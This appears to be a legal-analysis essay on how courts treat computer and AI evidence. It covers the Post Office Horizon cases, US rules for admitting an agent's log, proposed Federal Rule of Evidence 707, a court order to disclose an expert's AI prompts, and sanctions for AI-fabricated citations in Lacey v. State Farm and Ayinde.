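English courts presume that a machine was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer was operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997 because it considered the requirement burdensome and accepted the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or result from data entered incorrectly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000, while the Post Office was installing Horizon in its branches.

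To displace the presumption, a defendant need only produce some evidence of a fault, and the prosecution must then prove that the system was reliable. Producing that evidence was hard for sub-postmasters, who could see only their screens and the shortfalls, because the evidence of faults was in Fujitsu's error log. The Law Commission's reasoning also fails for the errors that matter most. A bug that duplicates a transfer at one branch in a few hundred is neither obvious nor a typing mistake, and the system can work well everywhere else.

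The operators eventually won in the civil courts. In Bates v Post Office, 555 claimants, most of them sub-postmasters, sued together. In March 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled on their contracts. As part of that ruling, he rejected the Post Office's argument that an operator who had signed off the accounts was bound by them even after disputing a shortfall through the helpline. In December 2019 he ruled on Horizon itself. He found that bugs had caused false shortfalls, that Fujitsu could alter branch data remotely, and that the first version of the system was "not remotely robust". Unlike Misra, the claimants by then had the error log and experts with time to study it.

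In April 2021, the Court of Appeal applied these findings in Hamilton v Post Office and quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it, including Misra's. The Post Office had treated a shortfall in an unreliable system as a proven loss, which in effect left defendants to prove that no loss had occurred. The court upheld the other three convictions because Horizon data was not essential to them. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

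Hospital logs probably differ from Horizon in trustworthiness more because of access than because of what each system recorded. A patient who gets the log can compare it with the chart and question the staff under oath, whereas the sub-postmasters had to challenge a figure without seeing how the system had produced it. Hospital logs record simple events and Horizon calculated a balance, but Horizon's individual transactions were sometimes wrong too.

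To address that problem, the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of computer scientists and lawyers suggested in 2021 that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known faults, its security procedures and any audits of it. If these raised doubts, that party would have to prove that the faults had not affected the evidence. Disclosure would be easy for a well-run supplier, which should already have these documents. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption in criminal cases. It was wary of bringing back section 69 and wanted to keep routine material, such as text messages and photographs, outside any new test. A change confined to criminal cases would not help a client who sues an accountant over an AI agent's work.

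### How a US court would admit an agent's log

Suppose the accounting firm whose agent filed the wrong tax return is sued in a US federal court and wants to use the agent's log as evidence. The firm must authenticate the log and overcome any objection that it is hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that the statement is true.

To authenticate an item under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. For a machine record, Rule 901(b)(9) allows the party to do this by describing the process that made the record and showing that the process "produces an accurate result". An engineer might explain that the software writes an entry whenever the agent uses a tool, that its clock matches a standard time service, and that test entries were correct. The result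 here is the log entry, so the engineer doesn't need to show that the agent's answers were right.

Since December 2017, a written certificate has often been able to replace the engineer's testimony. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process, and rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data. Under the second rule, an expert typically certifies that the hash of the copy matches the hash of the original. A match shows that the copy is identical to the original, but not that the original was accurate. Under both rules, the party must give the other side notice and a chance to inspect the record and certificate. A Fujitsu engineer could probably have signed a certificate for Horizon data in good faith, so the main safeguard against inaccurate records is the other side's opportunity to investigate.

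The hearsay rule applies only to statements by people. ComplexDiscovery cites two federal appeal decisions that apply this rule to machine output. In United States v. Washington (2007), the court held that the raw output of a machine that had found drugs and alcohol in a driver's blood was not a statement by the laboratory's technicians. In United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado (2015), a man charged with illegally re-entering the United States said that he had been arrested in Mexico. Prosecutors used a satellite image with a marker, labelled with GPS coordinates, north of the border. The court held that the marker was not hearsay if the program had placed it automatically from the coordinates, but that a marker placed and labelled by hand would have been.

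An agent's log mixes both kinds of entry. The firm can offer entries that contain a person's statement under rule 803(6), the hearsay exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at about the time of the event. The business must also have kept the record in the course of its regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. The judge can still exclude the record if the other side shows that its source or the way it was made is untrustworthy. If the client offers the log against the firm, hearsay is less of an obstacle, because the rules generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against that party.

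| Evidence from the tax example | Whose statement is it? | What the firm would probably have to show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened the oven invoice at 09:03 | Nobody's; the software made the entry | That the logging process is accurate |
| The manager approved version 1 at 11:30 | Arguably the manager's | The same, and that the approval is a business record |
| The sub-agent returned $84,000 | Nobody's, if offered only to show what it returned | That the logging process is accurate |
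| An AI tool's finding that the sub-agent caused the error | Nobody's, but it resembles an expert's opinion | That the tool's method is reliable |

Logs that the software writes during the work fit the business-record exception well. In Palmer v. Hoffman (1943), the US Supreme Court refused to treat a train driver's statement about an accident as a business record, because the railway had taken it with litigation in mind. A summary of the agent's run that the firm writes after the client complains would be open to the same objection.

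A routine log can also be selective. One of ComplexDiscovery's model essays argues that an agent's log is "the first draft of its operator's defense", because the operator decides long before any dispute which events to record and how long to keep the records. The imaginary tutor who questions the essay points out that businesses always have an interest in their own records, and that rule 803(6) already lets judges deal with this. The essay's argument still supports a narrower conclusion, that the other side should be able to find out how the firm designed the log. The client's lawyers should therefore ask for the logging settings as well as the log.

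ComplexDiscovery reported in August 2026 that no court order had yet directly tested the authentication of an agent's log. The table is therefore a prediction based on cases about records from older machines.

### Proposed Rule 707

The last row of the table is the most difficult. If a human expert testified that the sub-agent had caused the error, rule 702 would require the firm to show that the opinion rested on sufficient facts and reliable methods. It isn't clear that the rule would apply if an employee with no expertise printed an AI tool's answer. This matters because automatic diagnosis of failed runs is often wrong, as Deng and colleagues found in their tests.

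The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules tried to close this gap with a new rule 707. Its first version, published for comment in August 2025, applied rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert. The committee's chair, Judge Furman (2026), reports in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that 59 written comments arrived by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad.

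A redraft the committee discussed in May 2026 covers only "artificial intelligence". The party offering the evidence must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies. The party must also give the other side reasonable notice. Under an explanatory note, judges should consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A certificate under rule 902(13) is not enough, according to the note, because authenticity is a lower standard than reliability.

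The redraft would not apply to most of an agent's log. It covers only evidence that would count as expert opinion if a witness gave it, and an entry recording that the agent opened a file would not. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, made the same distinction to the committee, using the example of Cellebrite, a tool that copies the contents of phones. Owens said that a plain copy may not need an expert, but that an AI tool's conclusions about patterns or relationships in the copy should face a stricter test.

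Furman explains that the narrower wording excludes such things as faxes, emails and phone extractions, which makes the rule more practical. It would also exclude a conventional accounting system like Horizon. That may be the right choice for a rule about AI, but it leaves out the kind of software that produced one of the worst failures of computer evidence on record.

Supporters argue the problem already exists. Owens told the committee that federal defenders were seeing AI evidence in their cases without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, said a judge could currently admit an AI tool's analysis through an ordinary witness with no rule 702 scrutiny. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule to prevent parties from using AI to avoid the safeguards that apply to human experts.

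The US Department of Justice would prefer no rule 707. It argued in a letter that the rule was "likely to create problems where few problems currently exist", as reported in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The department believes that rule 702 already covers AI evidence, according to the law firm Proskauer. Its representative also told the committee that many common tools combine AI with other technology, so lawyers would argue over which ones the rule covered. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) makes almost the opposite complaint, that the first version would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. The redraft partly addresses this by normally requiring an expert.

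The supporters have the better argument on the gap. If rule 702 clearly applied to an AI conclusion offered without an expert, the department would lose little from a rule confirming it. The objection about mixed technology is stronger. The redraft defines AI to include any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, which could cover a great deal of ordinary office software.

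In May, the committee decided not to publish the redraft and to take it to technical experts and litigators at its autumn meeting. Even then, the rule could not take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The October symposium was to consider whether the rule was necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* by LCJ, a group that campaigns for civil litigation reform. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their AI rules project.

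The same symposium was to discuss a draft rule 901(c) on evidence fabricated with generative AI, which would cover forged logs as well as fake videos. A party alleging fabrication would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe the allegation. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely genuine than not, a higher standard than rule 901 normally sets. The issue has seldom arisen so far. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had encountered a deepfake challenge. But an AI model can write a plausible agent log in seconds. A firm that had given an outside party the log's hash before the dispute would persuade the judge much more easily.

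## Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon: an expert witness and missing prompts

The rules on admitting an agent's log matter only if someone kept the log. In Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon, a federal court in Connecticut has ordered an environmental group to disclose the AI prompts that helped select documents for its expert witness. The group says it has none left. The AI only filtered documents and was not an agent, but an agent that searches a client's files makes the same kind of selection.

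The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF) sued in July 2021 over a fuel terminal on the New Haven waterfront. It argues that the operators failed to prepare the site for rising seas and stronger storms, which could wash oil and chemicals into nearby neighbourhoods. One defendant, Equilon, trades as Shell Oil Products US, and most accounts call the defendants Shell. CLF hired Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, to testify on what Shell had known about these risks and when. To do this, she had to review the documents Shell had handed over in discovery.

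### The AI review

On August 5, 2024, the two sides agreed by email to limit discovery from each other's experts. The agreement, which did not mention AI, protected draft reports and communications about the experts' opinions, including emails and notes.

*The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (Minerva26, 2026) reports CLF's account that Oreskes's assistant, the computational scientist Alexander Kaurov, ran the AI review on Microsoft's Azure cloud service between March and July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o returned lists of Bates numbers, the serial numbers lawyers stamp on the pages they hand over. CLF also disclosed the use of GPT-4.5, according to Minerva26's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026). Oreskes testified that she read every document the AI picked out and that AI generated nothing in her report.

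She served the report in early May 2025, about two months before the review ended. Even a full set of prompts would not show which ones had influenced the report unless they were dated.

In August 2025, CLF told Shell about the AI and said "no experimental prompts were stored". At her deposition in September, Oreskes described using "AI as a sieve" to find documents that might be relevant to a question. Shell emailed CLF asking for more material, and CLF replied with signed objections. On December 23, Shell asked the court to make CLF hand over the AI materials or, failing that, to penalise it for not preserving evidence, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil Co*.

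CLF's description of what it had kept changed over time. The August statement left open whether Kaurov had kept his final prompts. In a December declaration, he wrote that he "did not export or preserve a complete native prompt/output log", which did not rule out a partial one. By June 2026, CLF maintained that no log existed in any form. All three statements may be true, but Shell could reasonably want one precise answer.

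### Prompts as methodology

On May 18, 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish, who handles pretrial disputes in the case, granted Shell's motion and ordered CLF to disclose every AI prompt or query that Oreskes and her assistants had used to produce her report. The order appears to be the first federal decision of its kind, according to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026).

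Farrish reasoned that the other side may ask about an expert's methodology, and that Oreskes's methodology included how her team narrowed Shell's documents to a working set. Shell could therefore ask for the prompts the team used to narrow them.

CLF argued that the 2024 agreement protected prompts because they counted as "notes". Farrish had already ruled in the same case that an agreement "must be quite clear" before it can keep relevant material out of discovery, and he did not think it was clear that a prompt was a note. Parties who want to protect prompts will have to name them in their agreement.

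CLF also argued that it had nothing to produce, because Oreskes had used search terms rather than prompts and Shell already had the search terms. Courts normally accept a party's statement that it has nothing to produce unless the other side has solid evidence to the contrary. Kaurov's declaration was such evidence because it referred to prompts.

A list of search terms would not record the instructions given to a language model or any changes to them. A keyword search for "storm surge" finds the documents that contain those words, but a language model also needs an instruction about what to do with the term. "List documents that mention storm surge" and "list documents showing that the company expected storm surge to damage a terminal" contain the same search term but would return different documents. The second prompt might return a memo about flooded tanks that never uses the phrase and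 skip a weather report that does. Kaurov's declaration says that he used the prompts and outputs interactively, which suggests that he revised his instructions as he saw the results.

Farrish did not find that CLF was hiding anything, and he imposed no sanctions. According to The Initial Report's *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (2026), CLF had to revise its discovery responses and, if it had nothing more to produce, sign a response saying it had searched diligently. If prompts turned up later, the court could penalise CLF for violating the order.

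On June 1, the day of the deadline, CLF asked the district judge, Vernon Oliver, to overturn the order. On June 3, he put it on hold while he considered the request. Shell argued that it couldn't cross-examine Oreskes properly without the prompts (Clark, 2026, *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*). It also told the court that AI deserved no "special, unwritten discovery rules" (eDiscovery Today, 2026).

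### Prompts as part of the basis for an opinion

Oliver heard argument, accepted a further explanation from CLF of how the team had used the AI, and rejected all of CLF's objections in November 2026. Minerva26 says he signed the order on November 6 and 11, but its chronology puts the ruling on November 20. CLF has until December 18 to comply.

A district judge can overturn a magistrate judge's discovery ruling only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law, so upholding Farrish's order might have meant only that his view was reasonable. But Oliver added his own ground, based on Rule 26(a)(2)(B)(i) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires a hired expert's report to contain a complete statement of her opinions and "the basis and reasons for them". He held that the prompts a team uses to decide which documents an expert reviews are part of that basis.

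Under the second ground, a party must disclose the basis for its expert's opinions without waiting for a request, whereas the other side has to ask about methodology. A party that leaves out required information can lose the right to use that information, or even the witness, unless the omission was justified or harmless.

The new ground also weakens CLF's objection that Shell had only emailed its requests and that a court can't enforce an informal email. The duty to disclose the basis for an opinion doesn't depend on a request, and CLF hadn't raised the problem in its signed responses in September 2025. In June, Minerva26 had considered this objection the argument most likely to decide the dispute.

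CLF's work-product objection relied on the protection for material that a party's side prepares for a lawsuit. The federal rules protect an expert's draft reports and most of her communications with the lawyers who hired her. Under the official notes to those rules, the other side can still ask about her tests and about what she told anyone else about her opinions. An assistant's prompts to an AI model seem to fall outside the protection. The objection would have been stronger if CLF's lawyers had written the prompts.

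The burden objection was weak because one assistant did the review in one cloud environment over about five months, so a search for his prompts should not take long. CLF had more reason to worry that it could face sanctions if it signed a statement that no prompts existed and a fragment later turned up in Microsoft's logs. It can reduce that risk by listing exactly where it looked.

Oliver's second ground could apply too broadly. Experts have always searched libraries and sent assistants to find documents, and nobody expects a report to list every query. His reading makes most sense where the opinion concerns what a large collection of documents reveals, as it does here. Oreskes could read the documents the AI returned and discard the irrelevant ones, but she could not tell from them what it had missed. A human assistant could explain under oath why she had set a document aside, whereas Kaurov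 can explain only what he asked the model to do.

Shell has all of its own documents, so it can look for ones that help its case but that Oreskes didn't cite, and ask her about them. Without the lists that the model returned, though, Shell may be unable to tell whether she read a document and dismissed it or never saw it, and so whether to question her judgement or her search.

### Reconstructing the review

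Farrish's order covers prompts and queries, so a complete set of them would have satisfied it. Shell would also need the other records in this table to check how well the filter worked.

| Record | What it would show | What might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt, including the instructions around each search term | What the model looked for | Kaurov's code or notes, copies held by Microsoft, or his memory |
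| Model version | Which model made each selection | Azure account and billing records |
| Settings | How much of each document the model received, and how much its answers could vary | Kaurov's code |
| Document set | Whether the model received all of Shell's documents | Shell's own numbered copies, if Kaurov loaded them all |
| Returned lists | What the model picked and what it left out | Saved files of Bates numbers |
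| Human selections | What Oreskes read and rejected | Her files and the documents her report cites |

Microsoft probably can't supply the missing prompts. Its Azure service may keep prompts and outputs temporarily to monitor abuse, as Minerva26 points out, but it had probably deleted any copies from July 2025 well before Farrish's order. If the account had zero data retention, which means that the AI provider doesn't store prompts and outputs after processing, with some exceptions, Microsoft may have kept nothing. CLF should still ask, because courts generally expect a party to hand over material it can get from its cloud provider.

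An expert could try to reconstruct the review by writing several plausible instructions around the search terms that CLF disclosed and running each version over Shell's documents. The lost wording would matter little if every version returned nearly the same set, but if the sets differed widely, the selection would have depended on wording that nobody can now recover.

If the returned lists survive, sampling would give a more direct answer. Suppose the model picked 2,000 documents out of 50,000. Reviewers read a random 500 of the 48,000 it left out and find five (1%) that are relevant. That would suggest the model missed about 480 relevant documents, although with a sample this small the true number could easily be as low as about 160 or as high as about 1,100. Lawyers already use samples like this to check document-review software. The method doesn't require the prompts, so the returned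 lists may be the most useful of the missing records.

If CLF can't recover the prompts, Shell may ask again for sanctions. Rule 37(e) applies when a party loses electronic information that it should have kept for a lawsuit, because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the information can't be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the missing prompts. The judge can impose the harshest penalties, including an instruction to presume that the lost material was unfavourable, only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of it.

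Intent would be hard to prove on the public facts. No federal court had apparently ordered an expert to disclose prompts when Kaurov did the review, and CLF could have believed that the 2024 agreement covered them. It is less clear whether CLF took reasonable steps, because its lawsuit was nearly four years old when the review began and the review was central to its expert's work. According to Minerva26, the briefs don't say whether CLF's lawyers were involved in Kaurov's decision not to export a full log.

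Prompts that survive can also damage an expert. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) describes a lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people. ChatGPT prompts showed how an expert in the case had produced a report defending 3M. According to the blog Bits of Blocks, the jury awarded more than $61 million and assigned 30% of the liability to 3M. Nobody can say how much the prompts affected the verdict, but the case gives experts an obvious motive to keep no records. If courts treat missing prompts leniently, experts who keep good records will run a risk that others avoid.

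### Professionals who are not expert witnesses

Oliver's second ground applies only to witnesses who must write an expert report, mainly those a party hires to testify. An accountant whose client sues her over a tax return need not write one when she testifies about her own work.

The first ground applies more easily to other cases. In US federal courts, each side can seek any relevant material that is not privileged, if the request is proportionate to the case. In the invented case of the 300 supplier contracts, the client is suing because the law firm's search missed one. The associate's two-line instruction to the agent would be at least as relevant as Kaurov's prompts are in Connecticut, and the client could ask for it without relying on Farrish's order.

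The two situations differ more in what the professional had to keep. An expert witness normally works during a lawsuit or in preparation for one, so the duty to preserve evidence usually applies from her first prompt. The law firm, however, may finish its review two years before the client complains. If it routinely deleted the prompts after 180 days and had no reason to expect a claim, it has probably not committed spoliation.

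Lawyers who use AI to review documents for their lawsuits have more protection than expert witnesses do. In *Court Issues Production Order for AI Search Prompts*, Favro stresses that Farrish's decision concerns expert discovery, although parties have argued for decades over disclosing ordinary search terms. According to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026), protection depends less on the technology than on who wrote the prompts and why. Lawyers' prompts are likely to count as protected work product, while a party's own AI chats raise separate privilege questions.

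*Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking* (Cox, 2026) describes a copyright case in which prompts that lawyers wrote but no testifying witness used stayed protected, while the lawyers had to produce the prompts they had given to investigators or client witnesses to use. An accountant who first advises a client's lawyers in private and later agrees to testify could lose protection for her prompts in a similar way. She would be wise to keep separate, dated records of the two jobs, because the other side may ask for every prompt that influenced her testimony.

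## Lacey v. State Farm: AI-drafted legal work passed between two firms

When a court has no log of what an AI tool did, it can order the people who used the tool to explain under oath. Michael Wilner did this in April 2025 in Lacey v. State Farm, a California federal case about an insurer's handling of a claim, after he found false citations in a brief for the plaintiff, Jackie Lacey. Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, was the special master, a person the court appoints to manage part of a case. The Central District of California (2025) published his ruling with sworn declarations from Lacey's lawyers, which trace the AI-generated research from one law firm to another and into the brief.

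### From outline to filed brief

Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Lacey. On April 7, Wilner asked both sides to brief him on whether he should privately inspect documents that State Farm was withholding as privileged. Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was busy preparing for a trial. He did some quick research with the legal AI tools CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision and with Google's Gemini, then put the results into an outline for K&L Gates. He didn't tell K&L Gates that he had used AI, and nobody there asked whether he had.

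| April 2025 | What happened | Which citations the lawyers checked |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 | Copeland emails the outline to a partner and an associate at K&L Gates | None |
| 11 | The associate sends round a draft based on the outline and his own research | Those he had found himself |
| 12 | The K&L Gates partner and Copeland comment on the draft | None |
| 13 | Copeland approves a revised draft and says his firm will finalise and file it | None |
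| 14, about noon | Ellis George files the brief with Copeland's signature | None |
| 14, about 6 p.m. | The lawyers submit a corrected brief | The two that Wilner had questioned |

Each lawyer thought that someone else had checked the outline's citations or would do so. Copeland expected the drafters to check them. The associate believed that Copeland's firm already had, and the K&L Gates partner presumed that it would before filing.

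The brief had nearly persuaded Wilner, so he looked up two of its authorities to learn more. One case, Booth v. Allstate, didn't seem to exist, and a long quotation attributed to the other did not appear in it. He emailed the lawyers that afternoon. The corrected brief dropped both errors but kept about half a dozen others, and the associate's covering email said only that the two references had been "inadvertently included". After Wilner ordered the lawyers to state under oath who was responsible and whether they had used AI, he learned that they had.

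By his count, about nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way. At least two of the cited cases did not exist. Other errors were invented quotations from real cases and wrong page numbers.

K&L Gates argued that it should not be sanctioned because its lawyers had not used AI, known about its use, or signed or filed the brief. Wilner sanctioned both firms. He found their collective conduct "tantamount to bad faith" and suggested that the worst part was sending him a second defective brief without disclosing the AI use. He struck the briefs, denied Lacey's motion for documents and inspection, and ordered the firms to pay $31,100, including $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards the defence's. He did not penalise any individual lawyer because he considered their apologies sincere. Lacey was not at fault and did not have to pay, but she still lost the motion.

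### Gaps in the sworn accounts

Copeland swore that he didn't know whether a tool had produced the errors or he had copied its results wrongly. AI almost certainly invented the nonexistent cases, but a wrong page number could easily be a human error. The outline that K&L Gates received doesn't show what each tool returned. The search histories of the three tools might have shown where the errors came from, but the ruling's list of attachments doesn't include any.

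The firms also lost track of their drafts. Between the noon filing and the corrected brief, Ellis George filed a version that was supposed to contain only cosmetic changes, but the false quotation in it had garbled text. Copeland could not say for certain how the quotation had changed, and his assistant had noticed that the team was working from several drafts. It is also unclear who made the last filing. Wilner attributed it to K&L Gates, but the K&L Gates partner swore that Copeland had made it. A record of each upload, with the account used and the file's hash, would have resolved this.

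Copeland and the two K&L Gates lawyers each swore that they had personally checked every citation in the first brief. Their lists of corrections are nearly identical, and all three contain the same two new mistakes. They place an Ohio decision from 2001 in volume 9 of the state's reports instead of volume 91, and they cite a New York decision to the wrong series. The lawyers had compared their findings, so the shared mistakes probably come from copied text and don't mean that anyone skipped the check. A research log showing when each lawyer opened each case would be better evidence of the checks than the lawyers' sworn statements.

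### How often courts find fabricated citations

Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026), up from 712 eleven months earlier (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). Only 1,390 of the cases date from 2026, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older ones during the year, and the totals overstate how fast the problem has grown.

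The quarterly number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. The latest figures will probably rise as he finds more decisions, but the decline through the first three quarters looks real. Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). In the UK, a barrister's separate count reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

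Courts rarely find out which tool was responsible. In a May 2026 copy of the database, only four of the 50 most recent entries name any possible tool, and Charlotin lists the use of AI as "implied" in 42. Three of the four name products made for lawyers, so Ellis George's argument that Copeland had mostly used professional tools was a weak excuse. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, though newer versions may do better. State Farm's own outside lawyers have also admitted filing citations to nonexistent authorities. According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, the lawyer responsible believed that her AI tool checked citations.

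Among the same 50 entries, people without a lawyer mostly received warnings, while the US lawyers who had to pay owed between $1,000 and $17,200. A federal judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute went further, barring a lawyer from the case and ordering him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

### The rules on delegated work

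Wilner relied on the federal rules of procedure and the court's own powers. A state bar or a client would also look at the rules of professional conduct. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules, which bind lawyers only in states that have adopted them, often with changes. California has its own versions of the four rules in this table.

| Model Rule | What it requires | What it leaves unsaid |
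|---|---|---|
| 1.1, competence | The skill, thoroughness and preparation that the work reasonably needs | How to prove that someone checked a citation |
| 1.4, communication | Keeping the client informed and consulting about how to pursue the client's aims | Whether to record what the lawyer told the client about AI |
| 5.1, supervising lawyers | Reasonable efforts to ensure that other lawyers follow the rules | What counts as evidence of supervision |
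| 5.3, help from nonlawyers | Reasonable efforts to ensure that their conduct fits the lawyer's own duties | Which actions of a software agent to log |

ABA Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies these rules to generative AI. Lawyers must understand a tool's limits and check its output, and how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. Managers must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make sure staff are trained. Lawyers must tell a client they used AI if the client asks, or if its output will influence a significant decision in the case. Under Model Rule 3.3, which the opinion also covers, a lawyer who discovers a false statement of law in a filing must correct it.

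K&L Gates already had the kind of policy the opinion recommends. It blocked lawyers from using legal AI tools they had not trained on, and neither of its lawyers on the brief had access. But the AI research came by email from another firm. An official comment to Rule 1.1 says that when several firms represent a client, they should ordinarily consult about who is responsible for what. Lacey's lawyers agreed on who would file the brief but not on who would check it. Labeling the top of the outline "AI research, citations not checked" would probably have prevented the episode.

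Opinion 512 works best for tools that give a lawyer text to check, but an agent may email the other side or file a document before anyone has read it. Rule 5.3 suits agents better because it covers an assistant's conduct as well as its written work. Bar guidance has begun to address software that does more than answer questions. The New York City Bar's Formal Opinion 2025-6, issued in December 2025, covers AI assistants that record and summarise client conversations. Under that opinion, lawyers must get the client's consent and should check the accuracy of summaries they rely on. For an agent that can file or send documents, the equivalent would be for a lawyer to approve the action beforehand, because a later check cannot undo it.

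Model Rule 1.15 requires lawyers to keep complete records of client money, and suggests keeping them for five years after the work ends. The Model Rules don't require similar records of how lawyers check their legal research.

A federal judge in Pennsylvania requires filers to disclose their use of generative AI and certify their citations, according to *Judges AI Orders Keep Trickling In as Fake Citations Persist*. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist. These requirements may remind lawyers to check, but they add little evidence that anyone did. In *Lacey*, Copeland's signature already certified, under the federal rules, that he had made a reasonable inquiry.

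### Ayinde v. Haringey

English lawyers have much the same duties. The High Court's June 2025 judgment in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) dealt with a homelessness case in which a trainee barrister had cited five nonexistent cases. The judges held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources even when someone else did the research, just as they must check a trainee's work.

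The barrister denied using AI. She said the false cases came from her own research list, but she had deleted it on a senior colleague's advice, 19 days after a judge ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. The list might not have helped her, but without it she had no document to show where the citations came from. The High Court concluded that either she had knowingly cited fake cases or her denial of using AI was untrue. Either would be contempt of court, but the judges decided not to start contempt proceedings.

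Other records led the court to find a paralegal at the law centre blameless. When the council's lawyers asked about the missing cases, she emailed a reply that dismissed the errors as "cosmetic", and at first she appeared to have written it. Internal emails and call notes later showed that the barrister had drafted it and that the paralegal had sent it on her supervisor's instructions.

The same emails looked bad for the supervising solicitor. His only recorded review of the draft was an instruction to change "me" and "I" to "we" and then send it.

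### Whether a log protects the lawyer

Good logs can expose people at a firm as well as protect them. In Ayinde, they showed that the paralegal had done her job properly and that the solicitor had barely reviewed the reply. In Lacey, a complete log would have confirmed the associate's claim that he had checked the cases he found himself, but it would also have shown that nobody opened the cases in the outline.

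An approval can look much worse if the log shows that it came too quickly for a proper review. Suppose an agent drafts a brief with 27 citations, and a lawyer needs three minutes to check each one, or 81 minutes in total. If the log shows that she opened the draft at 4:10 p.m. and approved it 40 seconds later, she had about a second and a half per citation. Without the log, she might testify that she "reviewed" the brief, and a client would struggle to disprove it.

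She may have a good explanation, such as having checked a printed copy that morning. As with hospital logs, time on screen is a poor measure of attention, and a lawyer who knows her firm measures it can leave the draft open without reading it. Records of the check itself are better evidence. For each citation, they should show which database she searched, which passage she opened and whether the quotation matched. Hicks describes free tools from the nonprofit Free Law Project for checking AI's work against court records, and a lawyer could save the dated result of such a check. But a check that only confirms whether a case exists would have caught two of the errors in Lacey and missed the invented quotations from real cases.

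Timestamps can also help a lawyer who had no real chance to check a brief. A Delaware federal judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over fabricated authorities but sanctioned only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, who was local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility anyway. A record of when he received it would support his account.

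A log therefore protects careful lawyers and harms careless ones, so clients have a reason to want it. Keeping no log doesn't make careless lawyers safe, because the false citation is in the filed brief and they had a duty to check it. They may avoid proof that they approved the citation in 40 seconds, but a firm that fears such proof would do better to change how it reviews work.

### The client's file

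When a lawyer stops acting for a client, Model Rule 1.16(d) requires the lawyer to hand over the papers to which the client is entitled, but it doesn't define those papers. According to ABA Formal Opinion 471 (2015), most states entitle the client to the entire file, with some exceptions, while others limit the client mainly to finished work and leave out drafts and internal notes. California's rule includes anything "reasonably necessary" to the representation, whether or not the client has paid for it.

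Under either approach, the client should get the filed brief. Copeland's outline would probably belong to the file in an entire-file state but perhaps not in a finished-work state. An agent's trace is harder to classify because it mixes research for the client with technical details and perhaps the software supplier's confidential instructions. There is a strong case for including a record of which citations someone checked, since the next lawyer would need it. Firms could avoid disputes over these records by stating in the engagement letter which ones the client will receive.

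A client who sues the firm can also seek the logs in discovery, even if they are not part of the file. The firm generally can't use attorney-client privilege against her, because the privilege is hers. The other side in the original case has a much weaker claim to the logs, because privilege and work-product rules usually protect a lawyer's research. But a lawyer can lose that protection once a court investigates misconduct. Lacey's lawyers gave Wilner the outline, and he attached it to a public ruling, where State Farm could read it. Clients' own chats with AI have less protection. A federal court in New York has held that conversations with chatbots are not privileged, according to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026).

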